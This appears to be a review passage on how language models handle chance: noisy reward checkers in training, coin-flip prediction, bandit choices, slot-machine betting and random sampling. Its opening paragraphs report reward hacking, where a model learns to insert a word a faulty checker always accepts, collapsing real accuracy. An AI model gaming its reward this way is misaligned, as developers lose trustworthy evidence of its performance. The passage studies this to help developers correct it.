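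According to Gupta and Joshi, the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, because the model cannot cause them. But if the checker always accepts answers containing a particular word, the model can learn to use that word. In one experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Using the word wasn't superstition, because it did earn the reward. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

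If developers know a checker's random error rates, they can correct for them. Cai and colleagues replace each observed reward r with

(r − f)/(1 − f − m).

For example, if f is 10% and m is 20%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. GRPO normally rescales rewards within each group, which would cancel this correction, so Cai and colleagues apply the corrected values directly.

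The correction becomes noisier as J approaches zero. When a coin toss decides the reward, J is zero, so the correction would require dividing by zero. They also propose a method that needs only m, which developers can estimate by having a second model recheck some of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this method improved scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Neither correction reliably handles errors that depend on what the model writes.

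Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models, the same family in which random rewards looked so effective. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. They recommend testing more than one family of models, using problems newer than the model, and including a run with random rewards for comparison. Without that run, developers could credit a faulty checker with an improvement that random rewards would also have produced.

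## How do language models behave in games of chance?

Rewards decided by coin toss change a language model's weights during training. After training, the weights no longer change, but the model can still react to chance outcomes listed in its prompt, such as coin flips or slot-machine results. Researchers call this in-context learning. As with the meta-trained agents described earlier, nobody sets the rate of this learning, so experimenters have to infer it from the model's answers.

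### Predicting coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and recorded the probability it gave to "heads". Every model favoured heads before it was shown any flips. Models trained only to predict text gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, even when the prompt described a biased coin and stated its odds. Models trained to follow instructions matched the stated odds more closely, especially when the prompt said the coin always landed on the same side.

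Example coin flips improved the models' predictions more than descriptions did. Three flips made the predictions much more accurate, although some error remained after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models start with poor estimates but update them roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

They also found that the models discount older flips. They showed each model 50 flips of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, followed by 50 flips with a 25% chance. They fitted a rule that keeps running counts of heads and tails and shrinks both counts by a fixed fraction before adding each new flip. After many flips, this rule is the same as updating with a constant learning rate. The table converts some of their results into learning rates and into the plain averages that would be equally precise if the odds were fixed.

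| Model | Share of the old counts kept | Learning rate | Equivalent plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 0.09 | 21 flips |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 16 flips |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.31 | 5 flips |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.53 | 3 flips |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2 flips |

Several models discount older flips severely, although Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight. At a learning rate of 0.69, the predicted chance of heads is 69 percentage points higher just after heads than just after tails. Some forgetting was appropriate because the odds changed halfway through. The fit may also exaggerate the forgetting. If a model pushes its predictions towards 0% or 100%, a rule with a short memory can match them better than a plain average, even if the model hasn't forgotten anything.

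*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips, one at a time, of a coin with a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. After each flip, the researchers asked the model to predict the next one and took the probability it gave to heads as its estimate of the coin's bias. A Bayesian learner that starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely would estimate (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which is 74.5% after 75 heads in 100 flips.

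The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went almost to 0% or 100%.

The larger models may have learned the odds better than this suggests. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict the next flip, so a model that gives heads a probability of 100% when the coin lands heads 75% of the time may be maximising (always choosing the likelier side). Asking for the percentage of heads would show whether the model had misjudged the coin.

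Both experiments show that models can learn which side of a coin comes up more often, so they follow the base rate to some extent. Models seem to vary widely in how much they also follow recent flips. The evidence for this comes from a coin whose odds changed, so it doesn't show how strongly the same models would favour recent flips of a coin with fixed odds.

### Two arms that pay the same

When a model chooses between options instead of predicting flips, its early choices affect what it sees later. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models play a space explorer looking for gold: a DeepSeek model, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, the last two from 2025. On each trial, the model read a list of its earlier visits and their results, then chose Planet X or Planet Y. Each planet had a 25% chance of yielding gold. Each model played 200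 runs of 100 trials at each of four settings for how randomly it picked its words.

The table gives results for the strictest setting, at which a model almost always gives its likeliest answer.

| Model | Runs with at least 80% of choices on one planet | Switched after a loss | Rewards per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 3% | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 95% | 3% | 24.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 9% | 25.4 |

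After a warm-up period, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 chose the same planet every time in about two-thirds of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 33% to 43%. Because the planets were equally rewarding, this fixation did not reduce the models' reward.

People in an earlier experiment split their choices between two planets 49% to 51% on average. At one of the less strict settings, DeepSeek's average split was exactly 50/50, but the share of choices going to each planet had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points across runs, compared with 18 across people. The standard deviation would have been 50 points if half the runs had chosen only one planet and the other half had chosen only the other.

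Luck probably determined which option many of these runs settled on. The models almost always chose X first, but at the strictest setting Gemini 2.5 chose X on only 61% of trials overall, so many runs must have switched to Y and stayed there. Since this setting leaves little randomness in the model's answers, the difference between runs most likely came from their early rewards. Identical agents settled on different options by chance, which is a fairly clear case of superstitious learning.

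Wang and colleagues explain the behaviour by fitting the same kind of value update as in Q-learning. The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, so one result barely changes an arm's value. The parameter that controls how consistently the agent picks the higher-valued arm (1/T in the Q-learning formula) reached its maximum allowed value of 5. An early lead therefore fades slowly and strongly affects choices.

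The cap of 5 makes this explanation incomplete. If one arm has a value of 0.25 and the untried arm has a value of 0, the fitted agent picks the first arm only 78% of the time, while DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 stayed with their arm after 97% of losses. The fitted agent is therefore too random to match them. A higher cap might fix this. Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions add a separate tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its reward, which might also fix it.

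The models also had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first. Making their answers more random only partly reduced their tendency to repeat a choice. At the most random setting, DeepSeek still repeated its choice after 85% of losses.

When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one on 95% to 98% of trials at the strictest setting. But the better planet was always X, the one they tended to choose first, so this test may overstate how well they learn.

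*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task where the better option is harder to find. Their agents repeatedly gave arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B (2024), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) each played 30 runs of 50 rounds. All three usually committed to one helper within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

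Even a careful learner that gave each helper 25 questions would sometimes choose wrongly, because the worse helper would get more answers right in about one run in five. The models' mistake was to stop checking after a handful of questions, when chance is even more likely to obscure a 10-point difference.

### Frequency bias, greed and training

A model can keep choosing one arm without learning anything from rewards. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025) tested three sizes of Gemma 2, a model family from 2024, on bandits with ten arms. They gave each model a history of random choices and then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance.

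Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias and suspect that it comes from training on text, where copying a pattern is often a good way to predict what comes next. In a bandit, the history consists of the model's own choices, so a model that copies it will keep repeating its first few choices. This looks like superstition but doesn't meet the definition, because the outcomes don't influence the choices. Changing the rewards in the history while keeping the choices the same would distinguish copying from superstition, since a model that only copies would behave as before.

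The largest model mostly avoided frequency bias but explored too little. It was greedy, meaning that it favoured the best arm among the few it had tried, and in 50 trials it tried only 6.5 of the ten arms on average. When the researchers made it try every arm first, it used the evidence well enough to perform nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm that gives a bonus to arms it has tried less often.

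Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the calculations of the upper confidence bound (UCB) method before each choice. The model identified the correct arm 87% of the time, but in those cases it chose that arm only 21% of the time. In 58% of them, it chose the best of the arms it had already tried.

They then trained the smallest model on bandits by reinforcement learning, which raised the share of arms it tried from about 40% to about 50%. Adding a reward of 1 for trying each new arm raised the share to 70%. Training also cut the frequency bias from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but the bias stayed high when there were many more.

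Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, looked more closely at what models learn from such training. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) on five-armed bandits in several ways and tested each version on 64 new bandits for 300 trials each. The last column shows the number of bandits on which an agent never chose the best arm from trial 150 onwards.

| Agent | Chose the best arm | Abandoned the best arm |
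|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 0 of 64 |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 79.8% | 3 of 64 |
| Trained on worked examples of UCB | 81.3% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 85.7% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 3 of 64 |
| Always the highest average so far | 71.7% | 16 of 64 |

Training raised average performance but made the model more likely to abandon the best arm permanently. The model did so on six bandits and UCB on three, but with counts this small the difference could easily be chance. The model's written reasoning is better evidence that the problem is real.

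UCB, as used in this experiment, gives an arm a bonus of 0.5 × √(log t / n), where t is the total number of trials and n is the number of times the agent has chosen that arm. The agent rewarded for matching UCB almost always described a similar formula with log(n + 1) in place of log t. With the same constant of 0.5, an arm tried once keeps a bonus of 0.42 until it is tried again, while UCB's bonus for it grows to 0.99 by trial 50 and 1.19 by trial 300. One unlucky result can therefore make the agent drop a good arm permanently, as Rothschild's seller might drop a good price.

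Chen and colleagues trace this to the reward. After the first few trials, UCB usually chooses the arm with the highest average, so a model can match most of its choices by being greedy.

### Playing a slot machine

A gambler can also decide how much to bet and when to stop. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 and a slot machine that won 30% of the time and paid three times the bet. Each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, so stopping at once would keep the most money on average. Each game continued until the model quit or ran out of money.

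In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could choose any bet from $5 to $100. The researchers tested all 32 combinations of five optional additions to the prompt: an instruction to the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a suggestion that there might be a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 1,600 games with each type of bet.

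| Model | Year | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2025 | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 0.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison isn't quite fair, because a player making $10 bets needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and most of the models stopped well before that. Lee and colleagues therefore ran more games in which the fixed bet equalled the largest bet the model could choose. Averaged over three models, bankruptcy was still 7 to 45 percentage points more common when the model chose its bets.

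Being able to change the bet after each round increased bankruptcies the most. When Llama 3.1 8B had to bet $70 every time, it usually stopped after its first loss, so it went bankrupt in only 2% of games. When it chose one bet at the start and had to keep it, the rate was 5%. When it could choose a new bet of up to $70 each round, the rate rose to 85%.

The prompt also had a large effect. The three-model comparison used all five additions to the prompt. With none of them, two of the three models never went bankrupt, whichever type of bet they made. In the main experiment, four models that chose their own bets went bankrupt in 11.5% of games with no additions and 59% with all five. Telling the models both the payout and the chance of winning seemed to help a little. The bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower with these two additions than with other combinations of the same size.

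To study goals separately, Lee and colleagues offered the models a safe exit and three gambles that each lost 10% of the stake on average but differed in risk. Asking the models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while asking them to maximise their reward had almost no effect. The four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that the researchers accessed online accounted for most of the increase. The rate for Llama and Gemma rose by 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

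A target can make risky bets sensible. Suppose a player at the slot machine has $50 and wants $150. Betting everything once succeeds 30% of the time. Repeated $5 bets succeed less than 9% of the time, because each bet loses money on average and small bets require many more rounds. A higher bankruptcy rate under a goal prompt is therefore weak evidence of irrational play. Raising the target during the game is harder to defend. Models that had to set a target raised it in 25% to 37% of games, counting only clearly stated goals.

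Lee and colleagues also report that models chased their losses. After one loss, the share of its balance that a model bet rose by an average of 58% when it could choose the amount, compared with 10% when bets were fixed. Some of this rise is arithmetic, since a player who bets $30 out of $100, loses and bets $30 again has raised the share from 30% to 43% without increasing the bet. The measure also counts any fall as zero, so bets that vary at random will appear to rise. The researchers describe it as a measure of exposure to risk rather than of larger bets.

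When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose its bets, about two-fifths of its bankruptcies came from losing everything on its first bet, so those bankruptcies can't have been reactions to earlier results.

### Do words about streaks show a belief?

The models often explained their bets, and some explanations sound like those of human gamblers. After three losses, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that the losses suggested "a potential cold streak". On a machine where the player wins 30% of the time, the chance of losing any given three rounds is 34%.

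Lee and colleagues searched the models' answers for words such as "pattern" and "trend", leaving out games whose prompt suggested a hidden pattern. In four models, this language was more common when the model chose its bets than when bets were fixed, by 0.8 to 7.9 percentage points. It was less common in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, by 2.3 and 6.0 points. But Llama had the largest increase in bankruptcy when it could choose its bets, so talk of patterns probably doesn't explain most of the risky betting.

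Word counts can also include denials of a belief, since a search for "pattern" also finds "there is no pattern". One of the paper's examples of a model wanting to win back its losses is a response in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote that "we might be tempted to increase the bet" but then added that this could use up its money. Lee and colleagues note that no human checked whether their keyword rules had classified the answers correctly.

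It is reasonable to treat a model's statement about a cold streak as a sign of belief if it helps predict the next bet beyond what the balance and recent results already predict. A player who expects the streak to continue should stop or bet less, while one who thinks a win is due should bet more. Otherwise, even a clear statement may just repeat how people write about gambling.

In the bandit experiments, Gemma 2 27B often correctly calculated which arm to choose and then chose another, so its reasoning was a poor guide to its choices. But Qwen 2.5 7B used an altered version of the UCB formula in its reasoning, and that version predicted its choices better than the real formula did.

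Activity inside a language model may predict risky betting without helping to cause it. Lee and colleagues used the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to predict, to a small extent, how aggressively the models would bet. Strengthening the activity that predicted large bets did not change the bets, but strengthening a different pattern, the average difference in activity between bold and cautious rounds, did change them. A phrase such as "cold streak" could also be a sign of risky betting without helping to cause it.

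### Producing random choices

If a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, someone predicting it should always say heads, but someone imitating it should say tails 49% of the time. A model that is good at predicting a coin can therefore be very bad at imitating one.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) tested eight models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In separate requests, they asked each model to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When asked for a 45% probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of 100 requests. All eight models nearly always gave the likelier answer, even when its probability was just above half. Setting Gemini to sample its words as randomly as possible made almost no difference.

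Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with one right answer causes or worsens this habit. Rewarding correct answers does push a model towards the likelier option, but Yang and Zhang did not compare models before and after such training.

Asking a model for ten answers in one reply brings the average closer to the target but makes the answers too regular. When the requested probability was 15%, most of the models tested usually gave exactly one "1" in ten, whereas independent draws would do so 35% of the time. Qwen 3 gave no "1" in 98.8% of its replies, compared with an expected 20%.

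In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) repeated this kind of test in late 2026 with six newer models that could reason before answering: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When one option was meant to be more likely, four of the six chose it every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely option in 6 of 960 answers and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. They should have chosen it about 17% of the time.

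Reasoning made this worse. The open models could also answer immediately, and Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9 to 18 percentage points when it reasoned first. Sampling a single word can produce a random choice, but a model that reasons usually reaches a conclusion that almost determines its final answer.

Foster also had the models make ten decisions in a row while showing them their earlier choices. When asked to choose evenly, five of the six models switched options on 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. People imitating a fair coin also switch too often, but only about 60% of the time in Farmer and colleagues' experiment. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, although only about 12 would be expected to by chance. Models often repeat their choices too much in bandit tasks, so a habit of repeating earlier choices can't explain both that result and the excessive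 switching here.

A random-number tool nearly solved the problem. When Foster let the models request a random number between 0 and 1, all six did so for nearly every decision, and they chose the less likely option 17% to 19% of the time, about as often as they should have.

The tool was less useful when the models had to decide for themselves whether to choose randomly. They played a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching it, so a predictable player can be beaten. In a sample of their reasoning without the tool, the models often calculated the right probabilities and then argued for a single choice. Gemma 4 wrote in one reply, "But since I have to pick one". When it had the tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every game decision and played close to the best mix of choices. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of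 decisions when the two options had equal prizes, but in only 7% when one offered a larger prize.
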